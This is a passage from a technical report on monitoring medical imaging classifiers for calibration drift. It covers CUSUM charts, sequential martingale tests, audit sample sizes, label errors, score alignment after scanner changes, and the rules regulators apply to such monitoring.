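
Both daily tests waste information because they start afresh every morning. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, described earlier for confirmed diagnoses, carries small deviations forward and also works on mean confidence. Let $x_i$ be the mean confidence on day $i$ and $\mu_0$ the reference mean. To detect a fall, the chart adds up

$$U_i = \max(0,\; U_{i-1} + \mu_0 - x_i - K)$$

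and raises an alarm when $U_i$ exceeds a limit $H$. As Franck and colleagues explain, $K$ is half the smallest change that the hospital wants to detect quickly, and $H$ sets the average time between false alarms.

In the invented series below, confidence is in per cent, the reference mean is 92.0 and the daily means have a standard deviation of 1.5. The hospital wants to catch a fall of 1.5 points, so $K$ is 0.75, and it sets $H$ at 7.5. A fault begins on day 5.

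| Day | Mean confidence | Fall below 92.0, minus 0.75 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4 | −1.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 92.9 | −1.65 | 0 |
| 4 | 91.8 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 5 | 90.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 91.6 | −0.35 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 89.4 | 1.85 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 90.6 | 0.65 | 3.10 |
| 9 | 89.9 | 1.35 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 0.05 | 4.50 |
| 11 | 89.7 | 1.55 | 6.05 |
| 12 | 90.1 | 1.15 | 7.20 |
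| 13 | 89.8 | 1.45 | 8.65 (alarm) |

The total was last at zero on day 4, which suggests that the change began on day 5. If the daily means are independent and follow a bell curve, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 days and detects a fall of 1.5 points in about 10 days. Testing each day separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about 52 days to detect the same fall.

These figures depend heavily on the reference mean, which has a standard error of 0.5 points when estimated from 900 images. If the hospital sets the mean 0.5 points too high, the chart gives a false alarm about every 86 days instead of every 930. If the mean is 0.5 points too low, the average delay doubles to 21 days.

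There is a good case for using this kind of chart to detect slow changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* argues that window-based methods tend to miss small, gradual shifts, which cumulative sums detect well. A hospital needs a second chart to detect rises in confidence, and can use the same method to track a drift statistic or the disagreement between two models. But neither confidence chart will detect a fall in accuracy if confidence stays the same.

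In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran such charts on two commercial products that read chest radiographs, using past images from British hospitals. For each finding, a chart compared the product's yes-or-no outputs with the rate expected for patients of that age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive output. On 898 radiographs from one site, four charts raised an alarm.

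Those alarms may be due to chance. Luis and colleagues gave each chart a false-alarm rate of about 5% and, as they acknowledge, did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, counting both directions, and chance alone would produce about four alarms on average. Their check for unusual images has a similar problem. It flagged 78 of the 898 radiographs, but they had set the threshold to flag a little under a tenth of the reference images, regardless of what those images looked like. At the second site, the platform deleted the monitoring data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them.

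### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Some tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the hospital checks after every case for years. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on betting. Each new case with a diagnosis gets a score for how unusual it is, for example one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. The program ranks this score among the earlier ones to get a p-value, which is small for an unusual case. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

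The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small, multiplying the stake each time by $1.5 - p$. A p-value of 0.10 multiplies it by 1.4, and one of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.6. Without a change the average factor is 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. Nine cases in a row at 0.10 would take it past 20. (The real program also spreads its money over bets on large p-values.) If $M_t$ is the stake after $t$ cases, then without a change

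$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for any } t) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

so an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

A plain test of this kind also reacts to harmless changes. WATCH therefore gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, using density ratios from a second model. Prinster and colleagues call the resulting stake a weighted conformal martingale. The guarantee now covers any covariate shift for which the weights are correct. An alarm means either that the relation between image and diagnosis has changed or that the images have shifted too far for the weights to work. A second martingale, which uses only the images and so needs no diagnoses, helps distinguish these two causes. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the second does not, the relation has probably changed.

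WATCH can therefore fail to raise an alarm when calibration worsens. In the earlier example, blurred images rose from 10% to 50% of the total and the confidence gap grew from 0.024 to 0.08, although the chance of disease given an image stayed the same. With correct weights, WATCH would treat this as a shift it can adapt to and would raise no alarm. It adapts its own prediction sets (lists of possible answers that should contain the true one), but the classifier's probabilities remain as overconfident as before.

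Podkopaev and Ramdas test more directly for harm. They choose a loss, such as the error rate or the Brier score, and a tolerance. From labelled source cases they compute an upper bound on the old average loss, and from labelled target cases a lower bound on the new one that holds at all times at once. The alarm sounds when

$$\text{lower bound on new loss} > \text{upper bound on old loss} + \text{tolerance}$$

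The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$, whatever kind of shift occurs. The method requires only independent cases and a loss with fixed limits. It works for the confidence gap, which is the average of confidence minus correctness, a difference that always lies between −1 and 1. It doesn't apply directly to the ECE, which isn't an average over individual cases.

Allowing for uncertainty in both the old and new error rates delays the alarm. In one simulation with 1,000 source cases, the upper bound on the source loss was about 0.025 above the measured loss. With that margin, an old error rate of 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.05, the lower bound on the new error rate would have to exceed 0.175 to raise an alarm.

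When the data may keep drifting, the test averages the loss over the whole period since deployment. If a classifier makes 10% errors for 3,000 labelled cases and 20% afterwards, its running average passes 15% only after another 3,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a version that avoids this delay by starting a fresh test at every case. Its guarantee is weaker, an average of at least $1/\delta$ cases before a false alarm.

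Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tabular datasets, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. When the relation between inputs and outcome changed, their martingales needed 115 to 192 cases on average to detect the change, and the risk tracker needed 475 to 813. The martingales were faster partly because they react to any change in the scores, while the risk tracker raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that the loss has risen. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

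Late diagnoses delay the alarm but don't invalidate these tests. Outcomes took 7 to 30 days to arrive in Kopanitsa's imaging system and two to eight weeks in the laboratory system. Positive biopsy results also arrive long before healthy patients complete follow-up, so the earliest labels contain too high a proportion of cancers.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) needs no labels but assumes that only prevalence changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead combines a few diagnoses with many unlabelled images. Suppose a second model supplies provisional diagnoses for 5,000 unlabelled images, and the classifier's error rate measured against them is 12%. On 200 images with real diagnoses, the classifier's error rate is 11% against the provisional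 diagnoses and 16% against the real ones. The corrected estimate is $0.12 + (0.16 - 0.11) = 0.17$.

This estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, so the limit on false alarms still holds. The provisional diagnoses can also make the estimate more precise. If, on 9% of images, the provisional and real diagnoses disagree about whether the classifier erred, the 200 real diagnoses give about the same precision as 290 would alone. The paper allows the classifier to supply the provisional diagnoses itself, but this doesn't help in counting errors, because the classifier's predictions would always match them. The experiments covered everyday images, language models and telecommunications, not medical images.

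### How many images an audit needs

To find out whether calibration has changed, the hospital draws a random sample of images from after the suspected change and obtains their diagnoses. If confidence minus correctness has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the images, detecting a change of $\Delta$ in the confidence gap with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.3^2}{\Delta^2}$$

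images, when the old gap is already known precisely.

| Change in the gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 71 | 283 | 785 | 1,766 |

If the old gap comes from an equally small audit, each audit needs twice as many images.

An equal loss of accuracy takes about as many when accuracy is near 0.90. For a perfectly calibrated classifier the gap is slightly cheaper to measure, because

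$$\text{Var}(\text{correctness}) = \text{Var}(\text{confidence} - \text{correctness}) + \text{Var}(\text{confidence})$$

If half the confidences are 0.99 and half are 0.81, an audit of the gap needs 257 images instead of 283. An audit of the full ECE would lose this small reduction because ECE is biased in small samples.

Suppose the hospital audits 283 images from day 5 onwards, and the old gap was 0.01. If mean confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.83, the gap is 0.07, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.11, which confirms the alarm. If accuracy is 0.89, the gap is still 0.01, with an interval of about −0.02 to 0.04. Accuracy has then fallen as much as confidence, and the audit rules out the increase of 0.05 that it was designed to find. A gap of 0.04 would be inconclusive, and the hospital would need more diagnoses. If it plans to keep adding images until the result is clear, it should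 use a sequential test for the audit too.

### Random sampling or sampling by confidence?

A random audit contains few of the images on which a classifier struggles. The hospital can choose more of them deliberately, provided that it weights the results. If image $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of entering the audit, the estimated gap over all $N$ images is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{audit}} \frac{\text{confidence}_i - \text{correctness}_i}{\pi_i}$$

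Suppose 9,000 images have high confidence and a gap of 0.02, and 1,000 have low confidence and a gap of 0.20. The overall gap is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.038$. An unweighted audit of 150 images from each group would give 0.11 and could confirm a false alarm. Weighting each audited image by the number of images it represents, 60 for high confidence and about 7 for low confidence, gives 0.038.

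The next table assumes that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 in the high-confidence group and 0.45 in the other.

| High-confidence and low-confidence images in the audit | Standard error, overall gap | Standard error, low-confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 270 and 30 (random, on average) | 0.014 | 0.082 |
| 240 and 60 | 0.013 | 0.058 |
| 150 and 150 | 0.015 | 0.037 |

Sampling by confidence hardly improves the overall estimate, and drawing equal numbers from each confidence group makes it slightly worse, because high-confidence images carry most of the weight. It is mainly useful for checking a small group properly, and the same is true of sampling by disease score. If the classifier flags 2% of patients, a random audit of 283 would include about six flagged patients, far too few to check the high probabilities on which doctors act.

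Auditing only the images the classifier is unsure about is a mistake, because the confident ones can never be selected and weighting the sample cannot make up for their absence. For example, the audit would miss a pneumothorax that was hidden by blur and scored as healthy with 0.97 confidence.

### When the reference diagnoses are wrong

The labels for an audit are often imperfect. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that pathology results and chart reviews are slow and costly, so hospitals are tempted to extract diagnoses from radiology reports with software. If such labels are wrong for a share $\epsilon$ of images, independently of the classifier's errors, a true accuracy of $a$ on a yes-or-no finding appears as

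$$a(1-\epsilon) + (1-a)\epsilon$$

With $a = 0.90$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, measured accuracy is 0.86, so a perfectly calibrated classifier appears overconfident by 0.04. If the reference period used the same labels, most of the problem disappears, because both periods have the same offset and a true fall of 0.05 is still measured as 0.045. But if new reporting software raises $\epsilon$ to 0.08, measured accuracy drops by another 0.024 although the classifier hasn't changed.

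One remedy is to estimate the label errors and correct for them, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* does when recalibrating medical image classifiers. This correction depends on an accurate estimate of $\epsilon$. If the hospital in the example believed that 10% of its labels were wrong instead of 5%, it would correct 0.86 to 0.95 and conclude that the classifier was underconfident.

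Labels from readers who have seen the classifier's answer can overstate its accuracy. Luis and colleagues asked readers over ten sessions whether they accepted the software's findings. In their fitted model, agreement at one of the two sites rose from about 70% to about 82%. They warn that this rise could reflect either growing reliance on the software or well-founded trust. The software did not change during the study, but a hospital that treated agreement as correctness would have recorded a gain in accuracy of about 12 percentage points.

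Independent readers still disagree, and hospitals often settle this by majority vote, which hides the doubt. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated data in which readers split 70 to 30 on one group of cases, so that the vote always went the same way. Temperature scaling on the majority labels lowered the ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the answer of a randomly chosen reader. They found that recalibrating with one randomly chosen reader per image worked as well as using the full set of opinions, though the disagreement in their medical images was synthetic. Where a biopsy can settle the question, it is a better reference than readers' opinions, because the share of readers who see cancer is not the probability of cancer.

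Changing the number of readers can by itself produce a false confirmation. Suppose each reader is right 90% of the time, independently of the others and of a classifier that is also right 90% of the time. The majority of three readers is right 97% of the time. The classifier's measured accuracy is 88% against that majority and 82% against a single reader. A hospital that used three readers for the reference period and one for the audit would therefore measure a drop of 6 percentage points even if the classifier had not changed.

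Finally, many diagnoses are made only because a doctor ordered further tests. For example, 1,000 patients might each have a score of 0.10, and exactly 100 of them might have the disease.

| | Patients | Diseased | Tested | Diseased among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 250 | 70 | 200 | 56 |
| No symptoms | 750 | 30 | 50 | 2 |

Among the 250 tested patients, 58 have the disease, or 23%, so the classifier's 10% looks much too low. Weighting each tested patient by the inverse of the chance of being tested recovers the true number of cases among all 1,000 patients: $56 \times 250/200 + 2 \times 750/50 = 100$, or 10%. This works only if the records contain whatever led the doctors to test, and if the doctors tested some patients in every group. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because each of the two diseased patients without symptoms stands for 15,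 and a third would raise it from 10% to 11.5%.

Voluntary feedback has the same weakness, and it is harder to correct because the probability that a given report gets rated is unknown. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that clinicians at one hospital rated 14.9% of the software's reports over 13 weeks, and that 78.1% of the ratings were positive. The share of all reports that deserved a positive rating could be anywhere from 12%, if every unrated report was bad, to 97%, if every one was good. A random audit of 283 reports, read by people who had not seen the software's answer, would estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

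## What can be done once calibration is thought to have degraded?

The response should fit the cause, and several of the options need no new diagnoses. While a hospital looks for the cause, it can stop acting on the probabilities, for example by returning the radiologist's worklist to order of arrival. But urgent cases that the classifier would still have caught then wait behind earlier arrivals.

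### Matching the response to the cause

| Response | When it fits | New diagnoses needed? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the image | A single blurred or badly cropped image | No | Extra radiation, and the patient must still be there |
| Repair the acquisition | A faulty scanner part or a bad software update | No | The hospital has to find the fault |
| Refer cases to a reader | Some images are unreliable, and a monitor can tell which | Not for the referral itself | Misses errors that look normal to the monitor |
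| Adjust for prevalence | Only the share of diseased patients has changed | No | Does harm if the scanner has changed instead |
| Align the scores with the old ones | The scanner has changed, but the ranking and the prevalence haven't | No | Does harm if the prevalence has changed |
| Recalibrate | The ranking holds, but the probabilities are off | Yes, hundreds | Can't separate patients whose images look alike |
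| Retrain | The classifier no longer picks up the signs of disease | Yes, usually thousands | Slow, and produces a new version to validate |
| Withdraw | The ranking has failed, or nobody can find the cause | No | Loses whatever benefit the classifier still had |

If a radiograph cuts off the top of the lung, only a new image helps, because adjusting the classifier's score cannot supply information about the missing anatomy.

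Miscalibration caused by a software update is unusually easy to correct if the hospital keeps the raw detector data. The hospital can process the same few hundred images with the old and new software and compare the logits for each pair. In the report's first example, every logit would be lower by 1 with the new software, and adding 1 would restore the old probabilities. The comparison needs no diagnoses or assumption about prevalence, because both versions of each image come from the same patient.

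Referral works case by case, as with the brain-haemorrhage monitor described earlier. Fang and colleagues add in their policy brief on the monitor that four or five extra networks worked best, and that the gain from more training data levelled off at about a quarter of the full set, or some 4,600 labelled scans. A hospital that wants such a monitor for every finding would still have to label a lot of scans.

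The hospital can reuse the diagnoses from the audit to recalibrate the classifier, but the correction will be imprecise. Suppose it uses 283 audited images to fit one constant to add to every logit, and the outcomes vary as much as in the audit example. The standard error of the constant is about 0.20. When the corrected probability is 0.20, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.27, which matters if the worklist threshold is 0.20.

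### Aligning the scores after a scanner change

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a correction that uses only unlabelled images. They call it Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA). It changes the scores from the new scanner until their distribution matches the distribution on the old one:

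1. The program collects the classifier's scores on a reference set from the old scanner and on an alignment set from the new one, and computes the cumulative distribution of each.
2. It matches the scores at equal percentiles and joins the matched points with straight lines.
3. It passes every later score from the new scanner through this function.

If $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are the two cumulative distributions, the aligned score is

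$$p' = F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(p)\big)$$

Here is an invented example from breast screening.

| Percentile | 50th | 80th | 90th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the old scanner | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Score on the new scanner | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

A new score of 0.38 becomes 0.20. A score of 0.30, halfway between 0.22 and 0.38, becomes 0.15. If the programme recalls women who score 0.20 or more, it would recall about 12% of women on the new scanner, up from 5% on the old one. Alignment brings this back to 5%.

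The method works if each percentile means the same thing on both scanners. With prevalence $\pi$, the share of women above a threshold is

$$\pi\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

where sensitivity is the share of cancers above the threshold and specificity the share of healthy women below it. If neither the prevalence nor the ROC curve has changed, the top 5% contains the same share of cancers as before, so the old probabilities fit again. Roschewitz and colleagues state the second condition as an unchanged AUROC. That is slightly too weak, because two curves can enclose the same area and have different shapes.

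They trained a network on British mammograms and set its threshold on a Hologic scanner so that sensitivity equalled specificity. Then they tested it on scanners from three other manufacturers. In each of 500 repetitions they fitted the alignment on 1,000 cases and tested it on 2,500 others. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| New scanner | Country | Before alignment | After alignment |
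|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | United Kingdom | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare | United Kingdom | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The improvement on the Giotto scanner is large. On the other two scanners, alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but a loss in one offset the gain in the other.

UPA also reduced the ECE on a new scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference scanner. But an ECE of 0.13 is poor for screening, where about 2% of images show cancer. It is probably this high because nearly 23% of the training images showed cancer. UPA reproduces the calibration the classifier had on the reference scanner, so a hospital should correct the classifier's probabilities there first.

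The method gave good results with as few as 250 new cases, and its correction was close to its best with 500 new cases and 1,000 reference cases. Many screening sites collect 500 cases in days. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update that sharpened the images. They refitted the alignment every week on the previous two weeks' cases, and the balance soon recovered. A hospital with several scanners fits a separate alignment function for each.

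### The reviewer's objection

In the published *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer warns that UPA could create calibration errors if something other than the scanner had changed, and that nothing in an automated version would prevent this.

For example, suppose 5% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia and 8% of patients score above 0.50. Then an outbreak raises the prevalence to 20%. The scores rise, as they should, but UPA lowers them until only 8% of patients exceed 0.50 again. Of every 100 patients, 20 now have pneumonia but only 8 score above 0.50, so at least 12 of the 20 must score below it, however well the classifier ranks them. Alignment also hides the change, because the aligned histogram always looks like the old one, so any monitoring has to use the scores from before the correction.

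In reply, Roschewitz and colleagues recommended monitoring the images and the patients' characteristics alongside UPA. They also suggested waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, to look for other causes. In their paper, they now advise against automatic recalibration when the cause is unclear. If the new prevalence is known, the hospital can resample the reference set to match it before aligning.

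They added an experiment on lymph node slides in which only the prevalence changed. The more the prevalence changed, the more UPA altered the scores, which they present as evidence that UPA can detect such a shift. It can, but a new scanner also alters the scores, so the size of the correction doesn't identify the cause. In their reply, they in effect accept the objection and leave the decision to people and other tests.

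The same reviewer doubted that matching scores could make up for a scanner that produces worse images. Roschewitz and colleagues answered that AUROC had stayed near 0.89 on all the mammography scanners. That is a fair answer for those scanners, but it would not hold for the pathology model described earlier, whose AUROC fell by about 0.24 at one hospital. UPA keeps the order of the scores, so at that hospital it would have restored the usual number of high scores but given many of them to the wrong images.

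### Preparing the calibration before deployment

A developer can also prepare for degraded images in advance, using only labels collected before deployment. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) added random noise to the labelled validation images, then fitted temperature scaling and other standard calibration methods on them as usual. Each image received one of ten noise levels, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps from its normal level to chance.

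They tested this on everyday photographs with kinds of damage not used in the fitting. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) for three cases. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the value of a fitted step function that never falls as the score rises.

| Network and images | Calibration method | Fitted on clean images | Fitted on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.158 | 0.053 |
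| VGG19, ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | Isotonic regression | 0.122 | 0.029 |

In most of Tomani and colleagues' results, damaged images lowered the overall error. They write that this happened for every calibration method, but the second row is one of several exceptions. The averages also include images damaged so badly that accuracy was near chance, which favours any method that lowers confidence.

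On undamaged images, temperature scaling fitted this way did about as badly as no calibration. Isotonic regression avoided most of this loss, apparently because it can lower some scores and leave others unchanged. But it still assigns one probability to each score. Suppose a score of 0.03 means a 3% chance of pneumothorax on a sharp radiograph and 10% on a blurred one. If half the fitting images with that score are blurred, the fitted probability is 6.5%, which is too high for the sharp image and too low for the blurred one.

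Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later found a similar trade-off when they added texture photographs to the calibration data, which improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on source data. Tomani and colleagues used no medical images. Preparing the calibration for shift can reduce the harm from an undetected fault, but it should not replace monitoring.

### What the authorities ask for

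A hospital usually can't recalibrate or retrain a commercial classifier, so the response depends largely on what regulators require of the manufacturer. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) summarises the US and European rules.

In the United States, FDA guidance of August 2025 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to the product and the criteria for making them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, changes within its limits need no new submission. A plan could presumably cover recalibration for a new scanner. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* lists fast recalibration among the advantages of the American approach.

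The FDA's database of adverse events is less useful here. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, which found that drift can't be recorded in the database because it isn't an adverse event. If a classifier's probabilities slowly become too low, the database may therefore contain no record of the problem.

In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation obliges manufacturers to monitor their products on the market. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* notes that the AI Act adds a monitoring duty for high-risk systems, which include many clinical ones. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is meant for AI inside products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The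 Act also allows some predetermined changes without a new assessment, but Afdideh and colleagues find no European equivalent of the American plan.

As described, neither system specifies which measurements should trigger an update or at what threshold, so neither makes a loss of calibration a trigger for action.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found the same gap in AI monitoring generally. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. They report a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, too few reliable diagnoses or other correct answers to check against, and no settled way to choose baselines and alarm thresholds. One participant said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. Their list of problems in checking that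 a system still works includes drift but not calibration, and the closest point is another participant's complaint that people ignore the uncertainty of monitoring results. The document collects expert views, mainly with generative AI in mind, and is not binding.

In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* makes clinicians, physicists and safety staff jointly responsible for monitoring, which it compares to a car's regular roadworthiness test.

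### A proposal for linking alarms to decisions

AEGIS is an attempt to supply the missing rules. Each time a batch of new cases arrives, the manufacturer retrains the model, and the system approves the new version, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. A separate check determines whether to raise an alarm about the version already in use. If the system rejects the new version and raises an alarm about the current one, the hospital is left with a failing model and no replacement.

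Any one of three conditions raises the alarm.

| Condition for the model in use | Needs diagnoses? |
|---|---|
| Its performance on the new cases falls below a fixed minimum | Yes |
| Its performance on the new cases falls too far below its performance on a fixed benchmark | Yes |
| More than 90% of the monitored input features have shifted significantly | No |

Afdideh and colleagues tested the system on sepsis prediction from patient records. Five of the 11 rounds were scenarios built to trigger particular decisions, so they mainly confirm that the program follows its rules. A more informative test compared patients from two real hospitals.

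| Patients per batch | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of features that had shifted | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Batches above the threshold for minor drift (0.30) | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Batches above the alarm threshold (0.90) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The only trigger that works without diagnoses never fired when the hospital changed. The drift score grows with the size of the batch, because larger samples make smaller differences significant. The same two hospitals count as alike at 100 patients and different at 500. The sepsis rules that Afdideh and colleagues set out also leave a gap between thresholds. Minor drift ends at 0.70 and major drift starts above 0.90, so a score of 0.80 triggers neither response.

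The second test used software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The alarm went off whenever performance on the newest batch was lower than on the one before. In the third round, the average overlap with the experts' outlines fell from 0.748 to 0.745, triggering an alarm that Afdideh and colleagues call correct. But the overlap varied between patients by about 0.3, and the batches seem to have held about 200 patients each, so even a difference of 0.03 between batches would have been unremarkable.

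AEGIS can record the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but no decision in either test depended on it. A manufacturer could add a rule on the confidence gap, such as raising an alarm when an audit finds that it has grown by more than 0.05. Like the first two triggers, that rule would need diagnoses.
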